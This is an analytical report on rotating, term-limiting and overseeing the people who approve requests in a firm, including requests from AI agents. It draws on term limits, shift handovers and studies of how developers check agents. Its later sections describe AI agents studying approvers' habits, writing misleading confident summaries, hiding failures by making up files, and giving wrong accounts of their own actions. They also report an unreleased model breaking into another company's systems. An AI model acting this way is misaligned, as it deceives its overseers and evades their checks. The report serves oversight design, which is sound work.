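The two views of lobbyists could both be right. Lobbyists lose friends when legislators leave office, but the replacements may need lobbyists more because they know less about the subject. Term limits would then reduce capture through friendship and increase capture through dependence on information. In the firm, a supplier would lose a friendly approver if approvers rotated, but new approvers would depend more on the clerk who has run the approval queue for ten years. An AI system that prepares the requests could gain influence in the same way.

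Much of this evidence is opinion. Researchers asked legislators how much influence different groups had, and asked staff, lobbyists and reporters how things had changed over ten years. People who had heard for years that limits would strengthen the governor may have been quick to notice examples. New legislators can't compare the present with the time before they arrived, and veterans may resent the reform that is about to remove them. Asking the same questions in states without limits helps, because it shows whether people there also think the governor has become stronger. Some researchers also compared pairs of states with and without limits in detailed case studies. Budget records are less prone to these biases, since they show how much of a governor's proposal the legislature changed.

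The evidence on who enters office is more consistent. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states by Carey, Niemi and colleagues, found virtually no effect on the types of people elected. Niemi and Rulison, who also draw on work by Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser, report that the limits did not increase the share of seats held by women and minorities. The newcomers were as interested in long political careers as the people they replaced. As in Florence, shorter terms did not change who could compete for the seats.

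### Approvers who face no voters

A mayor who wants another term has to please voters, who lose money when he steals, but an approver has to please whoever renews her term. If that is the sales director, the hope of renewal will push her to approve his contracts. The accountability effect could then be as strong as it was for governors but harm the firm, and a term limit would remove a bad incentive instead of a good one.

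Even a well-meaning manager can reward only what he sees. The Brazilian mayors behaved better only where voters could notice the difference. A manager easily notices slow decisions and complaints from suppliers, but may never learn about a bad clause that an approver caught or missed. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago similarly argues that voters know little about what politicians do, so trying to please voters can keep politicians from doing what would serve those voters best.

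Approvers who badly want their terms renewed are also harder to judge. A careless one may read every contract closely until her manager renews her term, and then stop. Smart and Sturm's model in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* shows that a two-term limit can help voters with a similar problem. The limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their real preferences in their first term, and voters can more easily identify those they don't want.

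The findings about effort probably apply better to approvers. An approver in her last months may skip pages for the same reasons that legislators skip votes, even though she doesn't answer to voters. The firm could plant flawed requests throughout each approver's term and check whether she catches fewer near the end. Ferraz and Finan's result for local media suggests that regular outside checks could replace some of the discipline that comes from hoping for another term.

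### A single long term and the job after it

A long, nonrenewable term gives an approver time to learn and frees her from having to please whoever would decide on her renewal. The head of the U.S. Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, and judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single 12-year term.

With six seats and staggered two-year terms, the firm would replace three approvers a year. At any time, three would be in their first year and three in their last. With single six-year terms, it would replace one a year, so only one would be new and only one would be about to leave, with little left to lose.

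However, governors limited to one term, usually of four years, did worst on all four of Alt and colleagues' measures, because they could not be re-elected and voters had not yet judged their record in office. A longer single term would give officials more experience, but they would still be appointed without having been tested. The firm could test candidates by having them judge planted requests before it appoints them. A long single term, like a guaranteed minimum term, would need an exception for misconduct. Assigning requests at random would also help, because a long term gives suppliers more time to win over an approver.

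An approver who has to leave the role still needs another job. Termed-out legislators often run for another office, and in states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper house rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in an earlier draft of their study, found that last-term effort fell most among legislators who never sought office again. The prospect of another office thus kept the others working, in the interest of the voters who could elect them to it. A contracts approver's next job may come from a supplier, which would give the approver a reason to favor that supplier.

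A cooling-off rule is meant to weaken this pull by making her wait before she can join a company whose requests she has decided. Suppose a supplier would pay her 10,000 euros a year more than she could earn elsewhere for the ten years until she retires. A two-year ban would cut the value of the offer from 100,000 euros to 80,000, still a strong temptation. The delay may matter more than the lost pay, because she would have to trust the supplier to honour an unenforceable promise two years later, when the manager who made it might have left.

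A contracts lawyer whose skills are useful mainly to the firm's suppliers may refuse to become an approver unless the firm pays her while she is banned from working for them. The firm would also have to apply the ban to internal moves, because otherwise the sales director could promise her a job in his own department.

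## Accident reports and hospital trials on handing over a shift

An approver who finishes her term or her shift has to hand her work to somebody else. Unfinished work, such as a half-read contract, is easily lost. So is a doubt that she never wrote down, perhaps because a supplier's explanation seemed odd but she couldn't say why. Her successor also lacks her sense of what is normal. For example, she would look twice at an invoice sent on the 3rd by a supplier that always invoices at the end of the month, but her successor wouldn't know that the date was unusual.

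Oil platforms, refineries, control rooms and hospitals hand over work every day, and investigators have studied closely what happens when it goes wrong.

### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire there killed 167 people. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. Normally one pump ran while the other stood by, and each had a relief valve to protect it from high pressure. The disaster probably began as follows:

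1. During the day, pump A was out of service for maintenance. As a separate job, workers removed its relief valve for testing and covered the opening with a metal disc.
2. The day shift ended at 18:00, before anyone had put the valve back.
3. Later that evening pump B failed. The control room knew about the work on pump A but not about the valve, so the operators restarted pump A to keep production going.
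4. Condensate leaked past the disc and caught fire.

The platform's sign-off system should have prevented this by requiring a written permit for each maintenance job, so that nobody would start equipment while others were working on it. But neither the pump permit nor the valve permit referred to the other, and staff had probably filed them in different places, according to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers. Someone who found the first permit had no reason to look for a second. According to SPE's *Process Safety*, the valves were in a different part of the platform from the pumps, so an operator standing at the pump would not have seen the gap.

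The Press and Journal reports that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed the operators' ignorance on failings in both the handover and the permit system. Either a sentence from the day shift or a note on the pump's permit would have been enough alone to inform them.

Other failures made the disaster worse. The operating company kept the fire pumps on manual control while divers were in the water, and the first explosion damaged the controls so badly that the crew could not start the pumps, according to Road Safety Education Victoria's *Piper Alpha drilling platform explosion*. Even if the pumps had been running, scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads, a long-standing problem that Oil & Gas Journal (1990) describes. The inquiry could identify only the most likely cause because, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, little physical evidence remained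 and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

The firm could make the same mistake if it kept separate records for contracts and payments. Suppose the contracts approver has frozen a supplier's new bank account while she checks it. If the payment request doesn't show the freeze, the payments approver on the next shift may approve the payment.

### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to Brazier (2007). Workers were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. For over three hours, they pumped liquid into a 52-metre-tall distillation tower while the valve that should have let it out was closed. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack and ignited.

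In its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that supervisors and operators had communicated critical information about the startup poorly at the shift change, and that BP had no rule about what one shift had to tell the next. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, BP's own investigators blamed both the night and day shifts for not sending liquid to storage. The day shift therefore took over a startup that was already going wrong, without a clear account of its state.

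The instruments did not show the problem either. The level gauge covered only the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower, and it showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. A backup alarm failed to sound. The control screen did not make it obvious that much more liquid was going in than coming out. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably tired. All 15 people who died were in or near temporary trailers too close to the unit.

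BP's report emphasised that workers had not followed procedures, while the CSB put more weight on cost-cutting and on managers who had ignored warnings. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight, for example. If the CSB is right, a rule about handovers would have removed only one of many hazards.

Better communication might not have alerted the next shift. Most earlier startups of the unit had also produced high liquid levels in the tower, and nobody had investigated them. An operator who thinks a high level is normal has no reason to mention it, and if he does mention it, he may tell his successor not to worry.

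### Air traffic controllers in their first minutes

When an air traffic controller takes a break, a colleague takes over the aircraft that controller was directing. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) examined 1,965 cases from 2001 to 2004 in which an American controller's mistake let aircraft get too close to each other. Investigators listed the handover briefing as a cause in 455 of them. Of these, 21% happened in the controller's first ten minutes after taking over and 12% between 40 and 50 minutes.

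These percentages don't prove that the first minutes are more dangerous, because every controller works the first ten-minute period but many leave before the fifth. Suppose 1,000 controllers take over a position, half for 30 minutes and half for an hour, and each has a 1% chance of an error in any ten minutes. There will be about ten errors in each of the first three periods and five in each of the next three. The first period will have 22% of the errors and the fifth 11%, although the risk is the same in both. Bailey and colleagues could not calculate the true risk because they could not get records of how long controllers normally stayed in position.

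Their findings on what went wrong are more useful, though only 37 cases had enough detail to include. Investigators recorded an incomplete briefing 15 times and a new controller not using what she was told 14 times, so a successor can fail even after a complete briefing. In the first ten minutes, unused information was the more common problem, by nine to five.

Research at a London control centre, described in Fassert and Bezzina's *Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (2007), suggests one reason. Handovers there took 25 seconds on average. Controllers thought they needed about two minutes to form a full picture of the traffic, but video recordings showed that most senior controllers needed more than three. In the United States, the outgoing controller usually watches for less than 30 seconds after the handover, according to Bailey and colleagues. She therefore probably leaves before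 her successor fully understands the situation.

The London centre then tried a checklist called PRAWNS, which covered air pressure, runways, airports or adjacent sectors, weather, non-standard information and the paper strips that describe each flight. Handovers lengthened to 45 seconds. Incoming controllers asked more questions, and outgoing ones passed on fewer incomplete plans. Serious incidents linked to handovers also fell, but the trial lasted only four months, which is short for measuring rare events. Students found the checklist particularly helpful, while experienced controllers had mixed opinions.

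Safety staff in Portugal told Fassert and Bezzina that incidents in the ten minutes after a handover had fallen dramatically over two years. They credited compulsory handover training, but they gave no figures and worked for the organisation that had introduced the training.

Checklists also don't help if people don't use them. In a Canadian case, an air traffic controller asked for an immediate break and briefed his replacement in a hurry. He did not mention that two aircraft were on conflicting paths, and neither man used the checklist at the position. The unit later made the checklist compulsory.

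Two controllers often share a sector, one speaking to pilots and the other coordinating. The London researchers found that replacing both at once caused a significant loss of continuity, and *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* advises against it where possible. This is another reason for the firm to replace its approvers at staggered times.

### The I-PASS study of hospital handovers

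Doctors in training hand over their patients at the end of each shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a structured way of doing this in the children's wards of nine American and Canadian hospitals. They named it I-PASS after its five parts, which the firm could adapt:

| Part | What the doctor passes on | What the contracts approver could pass on |
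|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How much damage a wrong approval could do |
| Patient summary | The patient's history and treatment | The supplier's history, including two missed deliveries |
| Action list | What the next doctor must do | Which requests still need a decision |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What may go wrong, and what to do then | What to do if the supplier resubmits the refused amendment |
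| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The successor repeats the main points |

Besides receiving the list, trainees attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour practice session, and senior doctors watched handovers and gave feedback. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first six.

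Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each possible error without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
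| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, changed only slightly, and that change could be due to chance.

Starmer and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past and had no randomised control group, so we can't be sure that I-PASS caused the improvement. Hospitals may have been getting safer for other reasons, and the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients were simply healthier in the second period. The hospitals also started in three waves, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. A stronger design would have randomly chosen which hospitals started first and compared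 them with those still waiting.

The results also varied a lot between hospitals. Errors fell significantly in six of the nine, and in one they rose from 22 to 26 per 100 admissions, though that rise could be due to chance. The two hospitals that started with the highest error rates, both above 50 per 100 admissions, account for about two thirds of the net fall. A firm whose approvers already hand over their work well should expect a smaller gain.

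Later studies have improved handovers more easily than they have shown that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handovers. Eight of the nine handover elements were still better 18 months after the I-PASS intervention, but rates of readmission and complications did not differ significantly. *OrthoPass* cites a trial of another handover tool in which harm fell by almost 25%, but the trial had only 127 orthopaedic patients, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

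It is also hard to keep people following the method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised the share of trainees who followed the procedure from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that research now supports structured handovers in many settings, but that it is less certain that experienced doctors will keep using them. The British controllers were divided in the same way. Long-serving approvers have the most knowledge to pass on to a successor, but they may be the hardest to persuade to use a structured handover.

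### Errors that a newcomer catches

A handover also brings in someone who did not make the earlier decisions. The loan officers' successors in Argentina exposed bad loans, and inspectors new to a restaurant reported more violations. According to French training material for air traffic control, the incoming controller should look for anything the outgoing one has missed, such as two aircraft on a collision course.

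There is little direct evidence of how often a newcomer catches a mistake during a shift change. When the newcomer catches it in time, there is usually no accident and therefore no report. Investigators see the cases in which the newcomer missed the mistake or kept quiet about it.

Fassert and Bezzina describe two handovers in which the incoming air traffic controller asked no questions. In the French case, he took over from an old friend, noticed a conflict between two aircraft, and assumed that his friend must have dealt with it. In the Portuguese case, he was relieving his former instructor, who had only two aircraft to look after, and they chatted about football. Seconds after he took over, the two aircraft were too close, and he had to give an emergency instruction to separate them.

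Both men trusted someone they knew and respected. A new approver may similarly hesitate to question the colleague who trained her, so the firm loses much of the benefit of bringing in someone new if departing approvers pick and train their own successors.

A good briefing can also make a newcomer less independent. She has to understand her predecessor's plan to continue the work, but learning how he saw a request may lead her to accept what he accepted. The last part of I-PASS checks whether the listener has understood the message, not whether the message is right. The firm could give the successor a few open requests without her predecessor's notes, ask for her decisions, and only then let the two compare their reasons, since a disagreement probably means that one of them has missed something.

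### Shifts, duty rosters and long postings

Most of this evidence concerns handovers between people who will both be back the next day. The firm could use daily shifts, a duty roster on which its approvers take turns, or long postings, and each loses something different. The table shows one approver's seat.

| Arrangement | Handovers of the seat | Where the predecessor is afterwards | What is most likely to get lost |
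|---|---|---|---|
| Two shifts a day, 250 days a year | 500 a year | Back the next day | Requests that are half finished |
| One week on duty at a time | 52 a year | At another desk | Requests that take more than a week |
| Two-year term | One every two years | In another post, or gone | Suppliers' histories and a sense of what is normal |

People who hand over every day get plenty of practice, and a confused successor can ask their predecessor questions the next day. But a long negotiation may pass between so many people that nobody follows it from start to finish.

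Longer postings mean fewer handovers that could go wrong, but much more information has to be passed on at each one. A 45-second checklist is enough for aircraft that will have landed within the hour, but it can't convey two years of dealings with a supplier. This is why audit firms have the next partner shadow the current one.

Approvers also spend a larger share of a shorter posting learning the job. If an approver needs three months to get to know the suppliers, she spends 25% of a one-year posting learning, 12.5% of a two-year posting and about 4% of a six-year one. If a firm moved its approvers every year, about a quarter of them would be learning at any time.

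Even a good handover passes knowledge to only one person, who will eventually leave too. In a digest for the 20th anniversary of the Texas City explosion, the CSB quotes the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, who argued that accidents happen because people do not use existing knowledge. The CSB recommends that organisations build systems to spread the lessons of past incidents. The firm could do this by keeping a searchable record of why approvers refused requests.

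The harm from changing a whole team is hard to measure. If a hospital replaces its team of trainee doctors every 28 days, a patient who stays two days has about a 7% chance of being there for the change, while one who stays two weeks has a 50% chance. Patients who experience a change will therefore tend to be sicker, and more of them would die even if the new team were just as good. Researchers have to compare patients who were equally ill and had been in hospital equally long.

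### Why accident reports give no rate of failure

Investigators start with an accident and work backwards. At Texas City, they interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the CSB. Nobody examines an uneventful shift this thoroughly, so we don't know how many equally poor handovers did no harm. On Piper Alpha, permits were often missing signatures or test results, and on most days no accident followed.

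Accident reports alone can't show whether poor handovers raise the risk of an accident, because they leave out the handovers that no accident followed. Suppose investigators find a poor handover before eight out of ten accidents. If five in ten ordinary handovers are poor, an accident is four times as likely after a poor handover as after a good one. If eight in ten ordinary handovers are poor, an accident is equally likely after either.

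Investigators' records can be unreliable too. Experts told Bailey and colleagues that investigators often recorded any breach of procedure, such as an unused checklist, even if it had nothing to do with the error. Controllers who expect punishment also have a reason not to explain what they were thinking.

The firm could avoid much of this problem because its software records every request and every change of approver. Suppose it plants flawed requests throughout the year, and approvers approve six of 60 in their first week after a handover and 20 of 400 later. An incident report would list 20 late failures and six early ones, but the failure rate would be 10% in the first week and 5% afterwards.

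## Evidence from human approval of AI systems

People have approved the actions of AI agents for only a few years, whereas they have handed over shifts and transferred officials for generations. The evidence from this work so far is mainly company rules, proposals for auditing AI companies and early research on how people oversee agents.

### One-year terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of powerful new models before their release and recommends what to do. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), members serve one-year terms, and the company expects the role of chair to rotate. The stated aim is to bring in fresh perspectives without losing knowledge and experience.

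These terms do little to prevent entrenchment or capture. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members and may reappoint them any number of times. The same person makes the final decision about a release and can do so without the group. The group therefore only advises, and the framework sets no term for the executive who signs off.

Annual renewal may even make the advice less independent, because a member who opposes a release will need the person whose plans she opposed to reappoint her within a year.

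Other parts of the framework are more useful. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group and the group's decisions and reasoning, so a new member can find out why her predecessors objected to something. The contracts lawyer in the firm, by contrast, had only the word "declined". Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and the board of directors can reverse a decision.

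The rules may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The announcement came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks from advanced AI.

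In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the group's role in looser terms than the 2025 framework had. The framework made the group responsible for reviewing every release in its scope, whereas under the newer document, decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. The difference may only reflect the style of a public post. It is unclear whether the rewrite will keep the one-year terms.

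### Fixed mandates for outside auditors

An outside auditor hired by an AI company has the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. A few large companies lead the field, so an auditor who loses one of them as a client loses much of the market. Periodic mandates, under which an auditor must give up a client after a set time, would give the auditor less to gain from pleasing that client. But auditors learn to examine AI systems largely by doing it, and one who must leave soon has less time to learn. A possible compromise is to require some rotation but admit only auditors who meet a minimum standard.

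This works only if enough auditors meet the standard. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies. They would follow internal discussions, read logs, question executives and contact government agencies directly. They would not have sign-off authority, because the government would have to decide what to do about their findings.

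Leicht accepts that evaluators who know a company well may become reluctant to criticise it. He expects this to matter less once the government, not the company, decides that an evaluation will take place, and he suggests rotating the evaluators. But he thinks that only METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, is close to being able to do the whole job, and that a second organisation, Apollo Research, is catching up. If these two swapped clients every three years, each would return to its first client after three years away. Rotating individual evaluators within METR would be easier, but a new evaluator might hesitate to expose a colleague's mistake, as a new audit partner might.

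Short placements would also leave little time to learn how a company works. Leicht complains that outside evaluators had only six days to investigate after an AI company invited them in. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its resident inspectors stay at one plant for up to seven years.

According to Leicht, a few American states, including California, have adopted schemes for private oversight of AI. If developers can choose their own auditors under such a scheme, limiting the auditors' tenure may have as little effect as it had in Gujarat.

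### How developers check the work of agents

Software developers were among the first people to oversee AI agents every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each in July and August 2025 (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). All used agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality.

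The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. The developers put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent and checking the finished code.

The developers found the code hard to check because they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how the code functioned in order to change something as small as a font size. When a developer asked the agent to fix a mistake, it might also change other parts of the code, so he had to review everything again.

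The developers saved time with shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and some took a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. How closely they checked also depended on the stakes. One developer read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

These findings give reasons both for and against rotation. Some developers had learned what their agent usually got right and wrong, which helped them decide where to guide it. A new approver would lack this knowledge. But that knowledge goes out of date when the firm switches to a new model. An approver who has stopped checking tax rates because the old agent never got them wrong may keep skipping them after the switch.

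A new approver may check what the previous one skipped, but may also adopt the same shortcuts. The 12 developers from one company worked on separate teams with no shared projects, but developers on different teams described similar habits. This suggests the shortcuts come more from the volume of work than from the person doing it. If so, reducing the workload would help more than replacing the approver.

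Interviews record what people say they do, so the study can't show how many errors the developers missed. The developers were also checking work they had asked for themselves, while the firm's approvers check requests from other departments. Agents have improved since mid-2025, and developers may now check them differently.

Dhanorkar and colleagues did not compare rotating approvers with permanent ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation but report no trial of it for people who oversee AI agents. The case for rotating the people who approve AI actions therefore still depends on evidence about auditors, judges and other officials. Much of this evidence applies, because a supplier who wants a contract approved can bribe an approver whether a person or an agent submits the request. But agents differ from suppliers and litigants in ways that could make rotation less effective.

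### An agent that remembers every approver

In the models of bribery, a supplier has to start again when a new approver arrives, but an AI agent that can read past decisions may not have to. It can learn that one approver never opens attachments and another approves almost everything late on Friday. It can then use this whenever the firm assigns a request to either of them, even years later.

Faster rotation would let the agents meet more approvers but learn less about each. Suppose they submit 50 requests a day and the firm draws six new approvers from the 60 every morning. After 40 working days, the agents would on average have met 59 of the 60 and seen about 33 decisions from each. If the same six approvers stayed throughout, the agents would have seen more than 300 decisions from each.

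It is still conjecture that an agent would use such a record to get a bad request approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files, but hiding failures is different from studying the habits of particular approvers.

The firm can control what the agents know, which gives it a remedy it doesn't have with a human supplier. It could assign each request to an approver only after an agent submits it, hide the approver's name and tell the agent only whether the request was approved and what to correct. An agent might still recognise an approver from the way she words her refusals.

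### A weakness that all approvers share

Replacing an approver helps if her successor has different weaknesses. A supplier who wins over one approver has to win over the next one too, but an AI agent can put the same kind of misleading summary on every request, and if it works on one approver, it may work on most of the 60 approvers. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and evidence that people trust AI models more when the models agree with them.

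Training could spread such a weakness further. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat every approval as a success, a model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired approvers accept them. This habit would be part of the model and wouldn't depend on remembering any particular approver, so changing all six approvers would not remove it.

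Adding an AI reviewer might not help either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an AI evaluator may make the same mistakes as the systems it checks.

To find out whether approvers share a weakness, the firm could plant a flawed request with either a plain or a persuasive summary, choosing at random which version each approver sees. If, over many such tests, only one or two approvers approve the persuasive version more often, replacing or retraining them may solve the problem. If nearly all of them do, the firm has to change what approvers see. For example, it could replace the agent's summary with a fixed form, or have approvers record their own view before they read the agent's recommendation, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

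### The agent as permanent staff

When American states limited legislators' terms, some influence may have passed to governors and staff who stayed. In the firm, the AI agents may be the ones who stay when the approvers rotate. Suppose the new contracts lawyer asks an agent why her predecessor refused the amendment in March. The agent replies that a signature was missing and the supplier has now provided it. Her predecessor actually refused because of the two missed deliveries, but the new lawyer has no way of knowing this and approves the amendment.

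The agent could mislead her without trying to, because AI agents can give wrong explanations even of their own actions. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that around 10% of the time, his agent was wrong about why it had done something, yet very confident. An experienced approver would remember the missed deliveries, but a new one has to rely on the agent's account. The more often the firm changes its approvers, the more often this happens.

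A good record would reduce this dependence, provided the approvers write it themselves and the agents can't edit it. If the firm wants an AI tool to search the record, it should use one that has no part in preparing requests, and the tool should show the original entry along with its answer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of what they did.

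### A pool that shrinks

Rotation requires a supply of people who can do the job. Most of the firm's 60 eligible employees presumably learned to judge contracts, payments or software by doing work that AI agents now do. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who has reviewed AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any. She may no longer notice when an important clause is missing, and a new employee may never have learned to.

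Suppose five of the 60 leave or lose their skills each year and the firm trains only two replacements. After ten years the pool will have shrunk to 30. The list might still have 60 names on it, because a firm that counts training certificates won't notice when people lose the skill.

The article's evidence is mostly about a different problem, people's trust in a system that is usually right. In flight simulator studies, professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though they had the information to catch the system's mistake. This shows that skilled people can fail to check, but not that they have lost their skills.

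If skills do fade, rotation could help by giving approvers time to practise, but only if the firm keeps some work away from its agents, which takes time and money. An approver who spends her time away reviewing AI drafts in another department will not be better prepared when she returns.

### A design for the firm

The firm with 60 eligible employees could combine these precautions with the lessons from other professions. Suppose it assigns two of its six approvers to contracts, two to payments and two to software releases. Each serves for two years, and the firm replaces one every four months.

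The firm should divide the work of running this system, because anyone who controlled all of it could control the approvals too.

| Task | Who does it | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the pool | The head of internal audit, who submits no requests | Departments admitting only people who favour them |
| Running the draw | The IT security team, with public lottery numbers and a published formula | Secret changes to the result |
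| Ruling on objections to an approver | A board member who is not an executive | Requesters removing the approvers they fear |
| Writing the handover note | The departing approver | The queue clerk or an AI agent controlling what a newcomer learns |
| Checking the log | An outside reviewer whom the board appoints | The people who run the system judging themselves |

#### The pool

Anyone who passes a test on sample requests, some of them flawed, can join the pool. Members retake the test each year without help from AI, so the firm will notice if their skills fade. The board should check which departments the successful candidates come from, because the head of internal audit could favour friends too.

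Contracts are the hardest case because only four people can judge an indemnity clause. Two of them are in post at a time, and one leaves each year. A two-year cooling-off period would leave only one candidate for each vacancy, so the choice couldn't be random. A one-year period would leave two candidates, and a supplier could still guess the next approver half the time. The firm needs to train more people before it can have both a long cooling-off period and an unpredictable draw.

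#### The draw

After the agent submits an ordinary request, the software picks one of the two approvers at random. An irreversible action also needs a second signature, from someone drawn that day from the qualified people who are not currently serving as approvers. European law similarly requires at least two people to confirm a match made by a system that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features.

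If 12 of the 60 people in the pool are compromised and all 60 can judge the request, the chance that both signers are compromised is 3.7%, compared with 20% for a single signer. But the chance that at least one of the two is compromised is 36%, and that person could block a good contract to help a rival supplier. The outside reviewer should therefore look at cases where the two signers disagreed.

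A resubmitted request goes back to the approver who refused it, with one appeal to a larger panel.

#### Objections

A department that objects to an approver must give a reason, such as a relative who works for the supplier. The board member decides and records the decision. If she removes an approver from a request, the software draws a replacement, so the department can't choose one.

The same board member must agree before anyone moves an approver out of her post early. When an approver's term ends, she gets her next post by a random draw from those she is qualified for.

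#### The handover note

The departing approver writes a note listing the refusals that still stand and the reasons for them, any promises to suppliers, and the mistakes the agents often make. The agents should not be able to read this note, because they would learn from it what approvers check. The successor shadows her for a month and decides a few open requests alone before reading the note.

#### The log

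The outside reviewer compares the actions agents carried out with the requests that went through the draw. The reviewer also re-examines a random sample of decisions, including refusals, and plants about 20 flawed requests a year with each approver.

Suppose a good approver misses 10% of flawed requests and one who has become careless misses 30%. If the firm retrains anyone who misses five or more of the 20 planted requests, it will catch a careless approver about 76% of the time and wrongly flag a good one about 4% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving approvers a break, rotating them or retraining them when they miss errors. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. An approver who learns to recognise planted requests could score well and still miss flaws in real ones.

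Before blaming an approver, the firm should check how much work she had. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that maximum, the firm should add approvers, slow the process down or pause its less important agents. To measure the effect of the load, the firm can have people judge the same requests with plenty of time and compare their decisions with hers.

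#### Testing the design

The firm could also test rotation. In each of the three pairs, it would keep one approver permanently and replace the other every six months, while the software divided requests between them at random. After a year, each group would have judged 60 planted requests. If the permanent approvers had missed 12 and the rotating ones six, the difference could easily be due to luck or to one unusually careful person. Ten firms running the same trial would together have 600 planted requests in each group, and 120 misses against 60 would be hard to explain by luck.
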